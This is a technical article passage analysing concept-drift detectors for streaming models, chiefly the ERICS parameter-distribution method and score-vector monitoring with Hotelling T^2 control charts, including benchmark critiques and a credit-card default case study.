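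With more weights, each one needs to narrow less to hide the same drift. In a model with 562 inputs, like the one for motion-sensor data, the variance of each of the other 561 weights would need to fall by only about 0.2%. In the earlier example of a gradient step, one expected label reduced the variance by 0.6%. If the weights were already narrowing at the 0.2% rate, the statistic would be about 0.55 before the drift and would drop to zero when the drift occurred. This is most likely while many weights are still settling, either early in training or after a previous drift. Once the filter's probabilities are about right, narrowing and widening roughly balance.

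The separate alarms for each input avoid this problem because they take the absolute value for each weight. In the twelve-word example, the reading is 0.55 for "prize" and 0.05 for each of the other words. But a shift in a single weight's mean can still cancel out a fall in its variance.

### False alarms and slow drift

Haug and Kasneci expect the statistic to keep declining on a stable stream, but it does so only if the training steps shrink over time. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around the optimum because each batch is a different sample. The statistic then fluctuates around a constant level, and the difference between its current and earlier averages fluctuates around zero.

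The ERICS alarm threshold reaches exactly zero $1/\beta$ batches after the last alarm, which is 1,000 batches for $\beta=0.001$. Well before then, an ordinary fluctuation will exceed it. ERICS then raises a false alarm and resets the threshold to the size of that fluctuation. The threshold immediately starts to fall again, and noise can produce another rise of that size, so the false alarms never stop on a noisy stable stream.

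Even a large drift prevents false alarms only temporarily. Suppose a drift causes a rise 100 times as large as the usual noise. The threshold falls to the noise level after about 300 batches for $\beta=0.0001$, or about 95 for $\beta=0.001$. After that, false alarms will probably recur at least every few hundred batches with the smaller value, and more often with the larger. In their later work on evaluating stream learners, Haug and colleagues define the time between false alarms as a performance measure, where longer is better. The decay rule effectively limits this time.

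A minimum threshold would help, and Nalisnick and colleagues show one way to set it. They resampled held-out data from the familiar source 50 times, computed their statistic for each resampled set, and put the threshold at the 99th percentile. In their main tests, this gave a false alarm rate between 0 and 5%. Someone running ERICS could record the rises over a stretch of stable data and keep the threshold from falling below a similar percentile of those rises. The stretch would have to be long, because successive rises share most of their data and so are far from independent.

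Slow, steady drift causes the opposite problem, since ERICS reacts only when movement speeds up. Suppose the mean of "prize" rises by 0.02 in every batch while its standard deviation stays at 0.2. The statistic is 0.005 each time, although over 50 batches the mean moves by 1.0, or five standard deviations. If the drift speeds up gradually, the statistic may not rise enough for ERICS to detect even the start of it.

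Because ERICS squares each step separately, it also loses the direction of movement. If the mean alternately rises and falls by 0.02 from one batch to the next, the statistic is again 0.005 in every batch, although the weight has no lasting change. A comparison with the distribution from 50 batches earlier would give 12.5 for the steady drift and zero for the alternating steps, but it would require storing older distributions.

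Other drift detectors also have such gaps. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) showed in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that commonly used schemes can miss drifts that follow certain patterns.

### Other ways to compare the distributions

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2022), in *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection*, distinguish most drift detectors by their metric, how they estimate it, and how they set the threshold. ERICS has the means and variances of both distributions, so it does not have to estimate its metric from samples. It could therefore switch to a different metric without changing how it trains the model.

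The table below applies five measures to a change in the weight's mean from 0 to 0.5 and in its variance from 1 to 0.75. The subscripts $o$ and $n$ stand for old and new, and $\Delta=\mu_n-\mu_o$. The last column shows how each measure changes if all the weight's possible values are multiplied by 10.

| Measure | Formula for one weight | Value | After rescaling by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERICS statistic | $\frac12\left\lvert\frac{\sigma_n^2+\Delta^2}{\sigma_o^2}-1\right\rvert$ | 0 | 0 |
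| KL divergence, new to old | $\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_n^2+\Delta^2}{\sigma_o^2}-1+\ln\frac{\sigma_o^2}{\sigma_n^2}\right)$ | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Symmetrised KL (both directions added) | $\frac12\left(\frac{\sigma_n^2+\Delta^2}{\sigma_o^2}+\frac{\sigma_o^2+\Delta^2}{\sigma_n^2}-2\right)$ | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Hellinger distance | $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_o\sigma_n}{\sigma_o^2+\sigma_n^2}}\;e^{-\Delta^2/4(\sigma_o^2+\sigma_n^2)}}$ | 0.200 | 0.200 |
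| Squared Wasserstein-2 distance | $\Delta^2+(\sigma_n-\sigma_o)^2$ | 0.268 | 26.8 |

Unlike the other measures, the ERICS statistic can be zero when the distributions differ. The measures are on different scales, so each would need its own threshold, and the value of 0.333 for symmetrised KL does not mean that it is more sensitive than the Hellinger distance.

Symmetrised KL removes the choice of direction. Its logs cancel, leaving the ERICS expression without its absolute value, calculated from new to old and from old to new and then added together. In the example, the two calculations give 0 and 0.333. A programmer could therefore obtain a proper divergence by running the existing formula twice, without the absolute value, and adding the results.

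The Hellinger distance lies between 0 and 1, so one extreme weight cannot dominate a moving average, but this limit is a drawback in large models. If 100 independent weights all change as shown in the table, the distance for the whole model is 0.99, and it hardly rises if another 100 weights do the same.

The squared Wasserstein-2 distance is the smallest average squared distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It stays finite even when the old spread is close to zero, whereas the same shift in the mean would make KL enormous. But it depends on the units of the weights. Measuring the length of an email in bytes instead of thousands of bytes makes its weight a thousand times smaller and the squared distance for that weight a million times smaller. Simply converting the parameter distributions to the new units doesn't change the other four measures. A change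 of units can still affect ERICS, though, because the size of its gradient steps depends on the size of the inputs.

### ERICS as a heuristic

A large shift in a weight's mean adds exactly as much to the ERICS statistic as to the KL divergence. But the statistic increases much more than KL when the variances of many weights grow together. If the variance of all 562 weights grows by 1%, the ERICS statistic is 2.81 and the KL divergence is 0.014 nats. This sensitivity would be an advantage over plain KL if drift reliably made parameters more uncertain.

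The evidence that ERICS measures drift is mixed. In *A Study on Metrics for Concept Drift Detection*, Yonekawa, Haruta and colleagues (2022) introduced sudden drifts into six data sets and tracked groups of ten small neural networks that kept learning. They measured how much each parameter varied across a group. When this spread responded to a drift, it usually fell before it rose, though sometimes it rose straight away. ERICS fits a spread to each weight, which is different from variation between networks. But if the fitted spread behaved similarly, it would shrink just as the means began to move, which is when cancellation does the most harm.

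Haug and Kasneci also give their formula a Bayesian interpretation, in which KL is the information gained from an update and drift accounts for any change in uncertainty that the update does not explain. This is a better argument than the derivation. When a Bayesian learner's model is correct, the entropy it loses equals, on average, the information it gains, so a lasting imbalance would suggest that the data no longer fit the model. To use this result, ERICS would need true posteriors and would have to average the statistic before taking the absolute value, so that chance fluctuations in opposite directions could cancel.

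Plain KL would fix the false zeros and the cancellation, both within a weight and across weights. It would also provide a valid link to model evidence. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability the model gives an email's label cannot change by more than $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. In the example where the probability of spam rose by 0.147, KL therefore had to be at least 0.043, and it was 0.144. But a large KL does not guarantee that predictions change. In the "prize" example, KL was 1.82 nats although the prediction stayed at 83.7%, so an alarm based on KL could still report a change that does not affect the predictions.

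Even with a different metric, the threshold could fall to zero, and steady movement between consecutive batches would not look like a rise. The first fault needs a minimum threshold, and the second needs a comparison with an older distribution.

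## How well did ERICS detect drift in tests?

In Haug and Kasneci's own experiments, ERICS had the shortest average delay of seven detectors. It also had the best balance of precision and recall when alarms could count as correct for more than 30 batches after a drift. However, its lead in delay depends on one data set and on measuring time in batches. In a later test by the same group, ERICS did no better than ADWIN.

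### Nine streams and six rivals

The experiments used four synthetic streams, each with 100,000 observations and 10% noise. SEA switches suddenly between simple rules on three numeric features. Agrawal moves gradually from one rule to another, and Mixed combines sudden and gradual changes between Agrawal rules. In Hyperplane, the boundary between the two classes rotates throughout the stream.

The other five streams came from public data sets: emails (Spambase), census records (Adult), motion-sensor readings (HAR), network traffic (KDD) and matches of the video game Dota 2. Nobody knows when such data drift naturally, so Haug and Kasneci shuffled the observations to remove any drift and then added drift at known points. They ranked the features by how much information each gives about the label, and randomly permuted the values of the top half after every 20% of the observations. This gave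 each data set four sudden drifts.

These drifts are large because each one affects the most informative half of the inputs at once, and they change both $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$. None of the nine streams contains purely virtual drift, so the experiments do not test whether ERICS ignores it. The description does not specify whether the permutation moved values between observations or between features. If it moved them between observations, the affected features would have become noise at the first drift, and the next three permutations would have changed nothing a model could learn.

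The six methods compared with ERICS all track prediction errors. ADWIN and DDM were described earlier, and RDDM is a variant of DDM. EWMA keeps an average of the errors, weighted toward recent ones. FHDDM and MDDM compare the recent rate of correct predictions with the best rate so far. All six monitored the errors of a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as data arrive, while ERICS monitored its own probit model.

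Alarms in the first 80 batches did not count for any detector. Spambase has only 460 batches and its first drift is at batch 92, so it had just 12 counted batches before that drift.

### The delays

The table gives the mean delay in batches for ERICS and three of the rivals.

| Stream | Drift | Batch size | ERICS | EWMA | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA | Sudden | 100 | 52.75 | 0.26 | 34.55 | 16.45 |
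| Agrawal | Gradual | 100 | 71.33 | 0.31 | 16.80 | 0.00 |
| Hyperplane | Incremental | 100 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 42.27 | 2.23 |
| Mixed | Sudden and gradual | 100 | 34.00 | 11.55 | 27.95 | 0.34 |
| Spambase | Sudden | 10 | 7.35 | 29.96 | 79.00 | 60.23 |
| Adult | Sudden | 50 | 2.61 | 172.57 | 63.15 | 488.39 |
| HAR | Sudden | 10 | 13.05 | 1.55 | 372.45 | 372.45 |
| KDD | Sudden | 100 | 22.01 | 0.55 | 50.35 | 0.00 |
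| Dota | Sudden | 100 | 44.04 | 43.40 | 25.32 | 514.72 |
| Mean | | | 27.68 | 29.17 | 79.09 | 161.65 |

The other three rivals had means between 132 and 145 batches.

EWMA detected drift faster than ERICS on six of the nine streams. EWMA's mean delay is higher only because of the Adult data set, which accounts for two thirds of its total delay. Without Adult, the mean delay is about 30.8 batches for ERICS and 11.2 for EWMA. Adult is a legitimate test and ERICS did very well on it, but one data set is weak evidence for an overall ranking. The median delay, which a single extreme value barely affects, is 22.0 batches for ERICS and 2.4 for EWMA.

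The mean delay is also calculated in batches, which vary in size from 10 observations on Spambase to 100 on Agrawal. Converted to observations, the mean delay is about 2,550 for ERICS, 1,640 for EWMA and 3,040 for ADWIN, and EWMA has the shortest delay even with Adult included.

Some of the largest delays are missed drifts. DDM's delays of 488.39 batches on Adult, 372.45 on HAR and 514.72 on Dota are each half the length of the stream. That is the average distance from four evenly spaced drifts to the end of the stream, so Haug and Kasneci apparently measured the delay for a missed drift up to that point. On this reading, DDM raised no alarm on these streams after the first drift. The same happened to ADWIN on HAR, and without that stream ADWIN's mean delay falls from 79.1 to 42.4 batches. A penalty for missed drifts is reasonable, but here its size depends on the length of the stream.

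DDM's shortest delays are no more informative. Haug and Kasneci note that it raised an alarm at almost every step on four data sets, which guarantees a delay near zero. Its mean delay of 161.65 therefore combines data sets where it raised alarms almost constantly with data sets where it raised none. EWMA's very short delays may also be partly due to frequent alarms, but the delays alone don't show whether they are.

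In the Hyperplane data, drift starts with the first observation, but alarms in the first 80 batches were supposed to be ignored. The reported delay of 2.00 batches must either be measured from a later point or include some of those alarms.

### Correct alarms and false alarms

Haug and colleagues later defined measures that make these trade-offs explicit. The detected change rate (DCR) is the share of known drifts followed by at least one alarm within a chosen detection range. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of alarms that fall outside every such range:

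$$\text{DCR}=\frac{\text{drifts with an alarm in range}}{\text{known drifts}},\qquad
\text{FDR}=1-\frac{\text{alarms in range}}{\text{all alarms}}.$$

DCR is another name for recall, and precision is 1 − FDR. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Neither recall nor FDR is much use alone, because a detector can get perfect recall by raising an alarm at every step and avoid false discoveries by never raising one.

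The mean time ratio (MTR) combines the mean time between false alarms (MTFA), the mean delay (MD) and the detected change rate:

$$\text{MTR}=\frac{\text{MTFA}}{\text{MD}}\times\text{DCR}.$$

Suppose a detector finds three of four drifts with a mean delay of 200 observations, and its false alarms are 5,000 observations apart on average. Its MTR is $5{,}000/200\times0.75=18.75$. MTR has no upper limit and depends on the length of the stream, so Haug and colleagues advise caution when comparing it across data sets.

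In the 2020 experiments, ERICS eventually found more than 90% of the known drifts, averaged over all data sets. At short detection ranges, its recall and precision were lower than those of some other detectors, which Haug and Kasneci attribute to the slowly adapting probit model. At longer ranges it had the highest precision, and beyond 30 batches it also had the highest F1 score. The F1 results are better evidence for ERICS than the delay table, because a detector can't get a high F1 score by raising alarms constantly.

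But a long range can also make false alarms look correct. With a range of 50 batches, the four drifts in Spambase cover 200 of the 380 batches that count, so a random alarm would have a 53% chance of being scored as correct. On KDD, with 1,000 batches, the chance would be 22%. An operator who needs to know about a drift within 10 or 20 batches would have been better off with one of the faster competing methods.

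ERICS is prone to repeated alarms, which also complicate the count. Suppose the detector in the example raised 20 alarms, of which 14 were false and six followed the three drifts it found. The formula above gives an FDR of 70%. Iovine and colleagues count only the first correct alarm for each drift and leave out the repeats, which makes the false alarm rate 14 out of 17, or 82%.

They also propose a score between 0 and 1 to replace MTR, which is undefined when there are fewer than two false alarms. The score is the product of the share of drifts found, the share of non-repeated alarms that are correct, and the share of the detection range left when the first alarm arrives. If the range in the example is 1,000 observations, the score is $0.75\times0.18\times0.80\approx0.11$. The detector's MTR of 18.75 does not show that most of its alarms are false.

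### Unequal settings and different models

Haug and Kasneci tuned ERICS separately for each data set but left the other detectors at their default settings. They mention no separate data for tuning, so they probably tuned ERICS on the same drifts they used to score it. Part of ERICS's lead could therefore come from the extra tuning, and the published results don't show how much.

*What Changed?* (2026) uses a fairer procedure. It tests each detector at its default settings and again after adjusting its sensitivity until it raises no false alarms on streams without drift. These streams have different random seeds from those used for scoring. ERICS would be awkward to adjust in this way because its threshold falls over time. The benchmark also includes a stream with purely virtual drift and one with no drift, both of which the ERICS experiments lacked.

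Repeated runs would also help, because the delay table for ERICS gives one figure per stream and doesn't show how much it would vary. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) ran each test with ten random seeds. On a SEA stream with gradual drift and imbalanced classes, one of the better detectors missed the drift in two of the ten runs, which a single run could easily have failed to show.

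The second confound is the base model. Iovine and colleagues measured its effect by running three detectors on the same stream of gradual drifts with three classifiers. The third detector, CUSUM, accumulates deviations in the error rate. The table shows the mean time ratios (higher is better).

| Detector | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Hoeffding adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 10.4 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
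| CUSUM | 14.2 | 40.4 | 22.9 |
| DDM | 29.6 | 1.1 | 14.4 |

On the same data, DDM ranked first with naive Bayes and last with the Hoeffding tree. Its average time between false alarms was 238,456 observations with naive Bayes and 1,408 with the Hoeffding tree. DDM also missed many drifts with naive Bayes, so the measure can rank a detector highly even when it often fails to detect drift.

In the ERICS experiments, DDM and the other competing detectors monitored the errors of a Hoeffding tree, while ERICS used a probit model. Some of DDM's poor results in 2020 may therefore come from the tree. The tree could also have helped the competing detectors, because it can represent more complicated relations than a probit model and, as Haug and Kasneci point out, can adapt faster. The experiments compare combinations of detector and model, so they can't separate the effect of one from the other.

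The 2026 benchmark offers no direct evidence about ERICS, because none of its ten detectors monitors model parameters. To compare the detectors fairly, Iovine and colleagues ran them all on the errors of one simple classifier, which divides the input space into a grid and counts the recent labels in each cell. ERICS could not use that classifier, which has no weights with a mean and a variance. It would be easier to run ADWIN, EWMA and the other detectors on the errors of ERICS's own probit model. If ERICS still performed better, the advantage would have to come from monitoring the parameters or from the tuning.

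### Later tests

In *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2022) compared ERICS and other detectors with their new detector, CDLEEDS. Haug and Kasneci, who developed ERICS, were also authors of this paper, so the test was not independent. But it removed most of the tuning advantage, because the team chose settings using one data set of bank marketing records and kept them for every data set. For ERICS, these were $M=90$ and $\beta=0.001$. The rival detectors again monitored the errors of a Hoeffding tree.

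The main score is the average of recall and 1 − FDR, calculated for detection ranges between 1% and 10% of the stream. ERICS averaged 0.55, compared with 0.56 for both ADWIN and EWMA (here called ECDD), 0.58 for CDLEEDS and 0.44 for DDM. These averages cover different streams because ERICS handles only two classes, so it has no results for three of the eleven data sets. On the eight streams it could process, ERICS averaged 0.553, compared with 0.575 for ADWIN and 0.556 for EWMA, so it no longer had the clear lead it had in 2020.

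ERICS had very short delays on seven of the eight streams, between 2 and 98 observations. On the eighth, SEA, its delay was 75,032 observations and its score was only 0.19. The delay of two observations, on Adult, is hard to trust, because two labels are very little evidence of whether the relation between inputs and targets has changed, and ERICS was averaging over 90 steps.

Frequent alarms would explain these results better. A detector that raises an alarm at every step has a recall of 1, and the share of its alarms that count as correct equals the share of the stream within range of a drift. With four drifts and an average range of 5.5% of the stream, that share is 22%, and the score is $(1+0.22)/2=0.61$. ERICS averaged 0.60 on the seven streams with short delays. Haug, Zürn and colleagues do not report how many alarms ERICS raised, so this explanation is an inference, but it fits the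 recurring false alarms that the falling threshold would produce. It doesn't explain the long period without alarms on SEA.

ERICS was also slower, averaging 3.68 milliseconds per update, compared with 0.12 to 0.14 milliseconds for the detectors that monitor error rates. ERICS is still fast enough for many streams, and part of the difference may come from the implementation.

The independent work on ERICS mostly tries to improve it. *Parameter Distribution Ensemble Learning for Sudden Concept Drift Detection* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2022) combines several ERICS detectors into E-ERICS, which tunes each detector automatically and decides by vote whether a drift has occurred. According to the abstract, which gives no figures, E-ERICS had much better precision, recall and F1 than the original, especially for sudden drift. Nguyen (2025) developed E-ERICS and a second extension, ERICS+3,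 in a doctoral thesis in Hanoi. An improvement from tuning and voting would suggest that single ERICS detectors are sensitive to their settings. It wouldn't show how ERICS compares with ADWIN or EWMA, and no independent test appears to compare them with equal tuning and the same base model.

### Alarms for individual pixels

Haug and Kasneci tested the alarms for individual inputs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They kept only the 3s and 8s, 10,398 images of 784 pixels each. They made 3 the positive class in the first half of the stream and 8 in the second, which reversed every label without changing the images.

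Haug and Kasneci then counted the alarms for each pixel over the 15 batches after the switch and drew the counts as an image, which resembled the difference between the average 3 and the average 8. Pixels where the two digits differ most tended to have the most alarms, which they take as a sign that ERICS finds the inputs most affected by a drift.

They compared the two images by eye and gave no numerical measure of agreement. Gradient training of the probit model would also produce much of the resemblance after any complete reversal of the labels. After the switch, each 8 raises the weights of its bright pixels and each 3 lowers them. At first, the model is wrong about nearly every image. If its errors are about equally confident, the changes over a batch add up to roughly the average 8 minus the average 3.

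The timing also differs from the other experiments. With 100 images per batch, the switch comes at about batch 52, within the first 80 batches, which Haug and Kasneci ignored in those experiments. However, the extra passes over each batch would have helped the model settle sooner.

Reversing every label causes about the largest real drift possible, so a detector that monitors error rates should catch it easily. Per-input alarms are useful because they might separate the inputs involved in a drift from the rest, but the only unaffected inputs in this experiment are pixels that carry little information. A harder test would change the relation between a few chosen pixels and the label, leave the other pixels alone, and count how many alarms fell on the changed ones.

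## Can gradients reveal drift while the parameters stay fixed?

A frozen model's gradients can reveal drift as long as labels keep arriving. The gradient for a new observation gives the direction in which training would move each parameter. These movements cancel out on average while the data is stable, but usually not after $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. *Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (Zhang, Bui and Apley, 2022) uses this fact to detect drift. The method works for models with a fixed set of parameters and a differentiable likelihood, including logistic regression and neural networks, but it doesn't directly apply to decision trees. It has a sounder mathematical basis than ERICS, but it needs a lot of stable data to set the alarm threshold and loses its reference point if the model keeps training.

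### Why the average push is zero

The score vector of an observation is the gradient of its log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters:

$$s(\theta;x,y)=\nabla_\theta\log P(y\mid x;\theta).$$

Logistic regression is the simplest example. It turns the weighted sum of an email's words into a probability of spam, $p$, and its score for word $j$ is $(y-p)\,x_j$, where $y$ is now 1 for spam and 0 for other emails. Suppose the filter gives emails containing only "prize" a 90% chance of being spam, and 90% of them are. The score for "prize" is 0.1 for each spam email, which would raise the weight, and −0.9 for each of the others, which would lower it. Since nine in ten are spam, the average score is zero.

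The same thing happens in any model whose probabilities are right. For a given input,

$$\sum_y P(y\mid x;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log P(y\mid x;\theta)=\sum_y\nabla_\theta P(y\mid x;\theta)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The first step holds because the gradient of a function's logarithm is the function's gradient divided by its value. The second holds because the probabilities of all the labels sum to 1 for any parameters. The result applies to each input separately, so a change in $P(X)$ alone can't shift the average.

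A model that is too simple for its data does not have the right probabilities. Its training scores still average to zero, because maximum-likelihood training ends where the gradient of the total log-likelihood is zero. But this average depends on scores from some inputs cancelling scores from others, so purely virtual drift can make it nonzero, just as it can shift such a model's best weights.

### Why the average moves after a drift

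Suppose the best parameters move from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_0+\Delta$ while the model stays at $\theta_0$. If $\Delta$ is small, the new probability of each label is about $1+s^\top\Delta$ times the old one. The average score under the new labels is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{new}[s]\approx\mathbb{E}_{old}\big[s\,(1+s^\top\Delta)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{old}[s\,s^\top]\,\Delta=I\,\Delta,$$

because the old average of $s$ is zero. The matrix $I$ is the Fisher information, the average product of the score vector with its own transpose. It measures how much a typical observation reveals about the parameters. In logistic regression, an email adds most to it when the filter's prediction is near 50%.

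The argument requires identifiable parameters, meaning that different parameters always give different predictions. If "prize" and "click" always occur together, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes no prediction, so $I\Delta$ is zero. Missing this change is harmless because $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. But the Fisher information then has no inverse, and the method needs one later. Large neural networks have many such combinations of parameters.

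The argument also covers only small changes. Zhang and colleagues expect large changes to shift the average score too, but know of no general theorem that guarantees it. Logistic regression with identifiable weights does have this guarantee. Its log-likelihood has a single peak, so the average score can be zero only if the old weights are still the best ones.

*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (Wu and Apley, 2026) extends the result to models that are too simple. If the expected log-likelihood has one stationary point, the average score moves whenever the best-fitting parameters move. It does not move when $P(Y\mid X)$ changes but those parameters stay the same. For example, if a regression model's errors double in size but still average to zero for every input, the average score stays at zero.

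### Drift without a change in the error rate

In the first section's example, "prize" and "invoice" emails were equally common, and their spam rates swapped without changing the error rate. The table shows how the scores respond to that swap and to a second, more lopsided change. In both cases the filter is a logistic regression fitted before the drift and then frozen.

| | Swap | Lopsided change |
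|---|---|---|
| Spam among "prize" emails | 90% → 80% | 70% → 95% |
| Spam among "invoice" emails | 80% → 90% | 30% → 55% |
| Error rate of the frozen filter | 15% → 15% | 30% → 30% |
| Error rate after retraining | 15% | 25% |
| Average score for "prize" | 0 → −0.05 | 0 → +0.125 |
| Average score for "invoice" | 0 → +0.05 | 0 → +0.125 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that such drift matters because an updated model would predict more accurately. This is true of the lopsided change, where retraining removes a sixth of the errors. After the swap, retraining doesn't change the share of correct labels, because the filter still marks everything as spam, but it improves the probabilities, and the average log loss falls from 0.453 to 0.413 nats.

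Detectors that monitor errors, like those in the 2026 benchmark by Iovine and colleagues, would miss both changes because errors don't rise in either column. Missing the swap could be acceptable to someone who only wants mail sorted into two folders, since an alarm would trigger retraining without changing any decision. It would not be acceptable to a lender who sets interest rates by the predicted probability of default. Missing the lopsided change is harder to defend, because a better filter is available even though the error rate is steady.

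### From scores to an alarm

A single score is mostly noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore average the recent ones, with weights that fade exponentially:

$$z_t=\lambda s_t+(1-\lambda)z_{t-1}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the average covers roughly the last 100 observations. Hotelling's $T^2$ statistic then reduces this vector to one number:

$$T_t^2=(z_t-\bar s)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z_t-\bar s),$$

where $\bar s$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of the scores on stable data. $T^2$ is a squared distance from the usual mean, and a given distance counts for more in directions where the scores normally vary little.

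In the swap example, the scores have variances of 0.045 for "prize" and 0.08 for "invoice" before the drift, with no covariance. After the drift, the moving average approaches −0.05 for "prize" and +0.05 for "invoice", where $T^2$ is $0.0025/0.045+0.0025/0.08\approx0.087$. On stable data with $\lambda=0.01$, $T^2$ averages about 0.010 and exceeds 0.069 for one email in a thousand. With the alarm threshold at 0.069, the shift in the mean alone would trigger an alarm after about 220 emails, but noise usually triggers it sooner.

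Because the reference weights stay frozen, the average score keeps growing if the best weights move a little further from them every day. ERICS compares consecutive batches, so it can miss this slow, steady drift.

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold, or control limit, using historical data. They fit a model to the data, run the chart over the same data, and discard unstable stretches. They then fit a new model to the earlier part of what remains, compute $T^2$ on the later part, and take the $1-\alpha$ quantile as the limit, where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate the operator will accept. They estimate the covariance matrix only from the earlier part, because reusing the later part could make the limit too low. They estimate the mean only from the later part, because a drift between the two parts could otherwise make the limit too high.

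Unlike $\beta$ in ERICS, $\alpha$ can be read directly as a false-alarm rate, but the rate is per observation. With $\alpha=0.001$, $T^2$ will exceed the limit about 100 times in a stable stream of 100,000 emails. These false alarms cluster because successive averages share almost all their data.

Virtual drift can also raise $T^2$. In a correctly specified linear regression, the score is proportional to the noise times the input, so if the inputs double in size, the mean score stays at zero but $T^2$ quadruples on average. Zhang and colleagues also recommend charting each component of the score separately, with upper and lower limits, because these charts react less to a change in variance.

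### Which parameters would change?

The relation $\mathbb{E}_{new}[s]\approx I\Delta$ also works in reverse. Multiplying the average score by the inverse of the Fisher information estimates how far each parameter would move if the model were free to adapt:

$$\Delta\approx I^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{new}[s].$$

For the swap, the formula gives −1.11 for "prize" and +0.63 for "invoice". The true changes in the best weights are −0.81 and +0.81. The signs are right, but the sizes are off by 37% and 23% because the formula is exact only for very small changes.

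Multiplying by the inverse matters most when inputs are correlated. In a linear regression with two standardized inputs whose correlation is 0.45, a change in the first weight alone shifts the second weight's average score by 45% as much as the first's. The multiplication removes this effect. ERICS has no such correction, which is one reason its alarms for individual inputs are hard to interpret.

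### Credit cards before the financial crisis

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 196,587 credit card customers of a large financial company. They used ten inputs, such as credit scores and balances, to predict whether a customer would default within nine months of opening an account. Only 3,536 did, so the team gave each default 7.5 times the weight of a non-default. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with 50 hidden units on data from 2003 to 2005, set the limits using 2006 data, and monitored from January 2007 to August 2008. With $\lambda=0.001$, the moving average covered about a week of customers.

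For the logistic regression, $T^2$ stayed above its limit from about March 2007. A chart of the classification error did so only from about January 2008, ten months later. The network's results were very similar. The estimated parameter changes included a rise in the intercept, meaning that applicants with the same characteristics had become more likely to default, and a fall in the weight for a credit score from an older model.

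The ten months are the lead over one competing method. The detection delay itself is unknown because nobody knows when the relation began to change. The competing method's result also depends on the probability at which a prediction counts as "default", which the team set at 0.1057. The year used to set the limits may not have been stable, since the chart for the intercept was consistently above its centre line from about June 2006. Limits based on more stable data might have triggered an alarm earlier. Labels also arrived late, because a customer who did not default entered the data nine months after opening an account. The March 2007 alarm therefore mostly concerned accounts opened around June 2006.

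### When the covariance matrix has no inverse

$T^2$ requires the inverse of $\Sigma$, which doesn't exist if the model has more parameters than training observations, or if some scores always move together. Zhang and colleagues describe three remedies.

The simplest approach is to monitor only some of the parameters, usually those in the network's last layer. That layer works like a regression on the features that the earlier layers compute, and its score is proportional to the prediction error times each feature. This approach misses a drift if the resulting errors are uncorrelated with all of these features.

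Another remedy is to add a small constant $\delta$ to every diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest $\delta$ that kept the largest eigenvalue at most 10,000 times the smallest. (The eigenvalues are the variances of the scores along the matrix's main directions.) If the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.000001, $\delta$ is about 0.0001, and a shift in the second direction counts for a hundredth of what it would without $\delta$.

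A pseudo-inverse drops the directions with very small eigenvalues and inverts the rest. The detector then misses any shift in the dropped directions, so Zhang and colleagues preferred the added constant.

### Setting the limit with less data

Estimating an extreme quantile takes many observations. For $\alpha=0.001$, Wu and Apley say that the original method generally needs at least 10,000 held-out observations, none of which can help to fit the model. They replace the held-out set with a bootstrap, a procedure that imitates new data by resampling the old:

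1. Draw a sample of the same size from the training data, with replacement, and refit the model to it. The sample misses about 36.8% of the observations.
2. Compute the scores of the missed observations under the refitted model. They stand in for future data.
3. Draw long sequences from these scores and compute their moving averages.
4. Repeat with many samples, and take the $1-\alpha$ quantile of $T^2$ at each time step as the limit for that step.

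The third step makes the averages too variable, because the missed observations are a small set with a mean of its own. Wu and Apley correct for this by dividing the variance by a factor that approaches

$$k=\frac{\lambda/(2-\lambda)+3.72/n}{\lambda/(2-\lambda)+1/n}$$

as monitoring continues. With $\lambda=0.01$ and $n=2{,}000$ training observations, $k$ is 1.25, so the uncorrected limit would be about 25% too high.

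In a test with a linear relation and 2,000 training observations, the false alarm rate stayed close to the intended 0.001 with the bootstrapped limits but rose above 0.06 with the original limits. Both versions use the same statistic, so bootstrapping improves calibration but not the ability to detect drift at a given limit.

Wu and Apley also tested a neural network on a simulated system of two masses joined by springs. Each of the 3,000 training observations recorded the positions and speeds of the masses at 20 moments, and the network predicted the system's energy at another moment. The network had four hidden layers of 32 units and a few thousand parameters, but the detector monitored only the 33 in the last layer. After 200 new observations, one mass became 10% heavier, the other became 20% heavier, and one spring became 30% stiffer.

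Over 8,000 repetitions, the false alarm rate before the change stayed near or below 0.001. After the change, the probability of an alarm at each observation rose quickly towards one, though more slowly when the measurements were noisy. With the original limits and little noise, the false alarm rate was almost 100 times too high. The experiment supports monitoring the last layer alone, but it can't show that the detector responds specifically to real drift. Heavier masses and a stiffer spring also change how the system moves, so $P(X)$ drifted along with $P(Y\mid X)$.

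### Networks with other training losses

Many networks aren't trained to maximize a likelihood. For these, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins*, replace the score with the gradient of whatever differentiable loss the network uses. The average of this gradient may not be zero on stable data, so they measure it there and look for departures from that value. The procedure is otherwise the same, but the theoretical guarantee no longer holds. Apley co-wrote this study and the other two, so none of them is an independent test.

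The team also used only the diagonal of $\Sigma$, ignoring all correlations between gradients. In one example, the detector monitored 3,600 parameters and had 200 observations to estimate the covariance matrix, so the full matrix could not have had an inverse. On a separate regression benchmark, the detector had shorter delays and fewer false alarms with the diagonal than with the full matrix.

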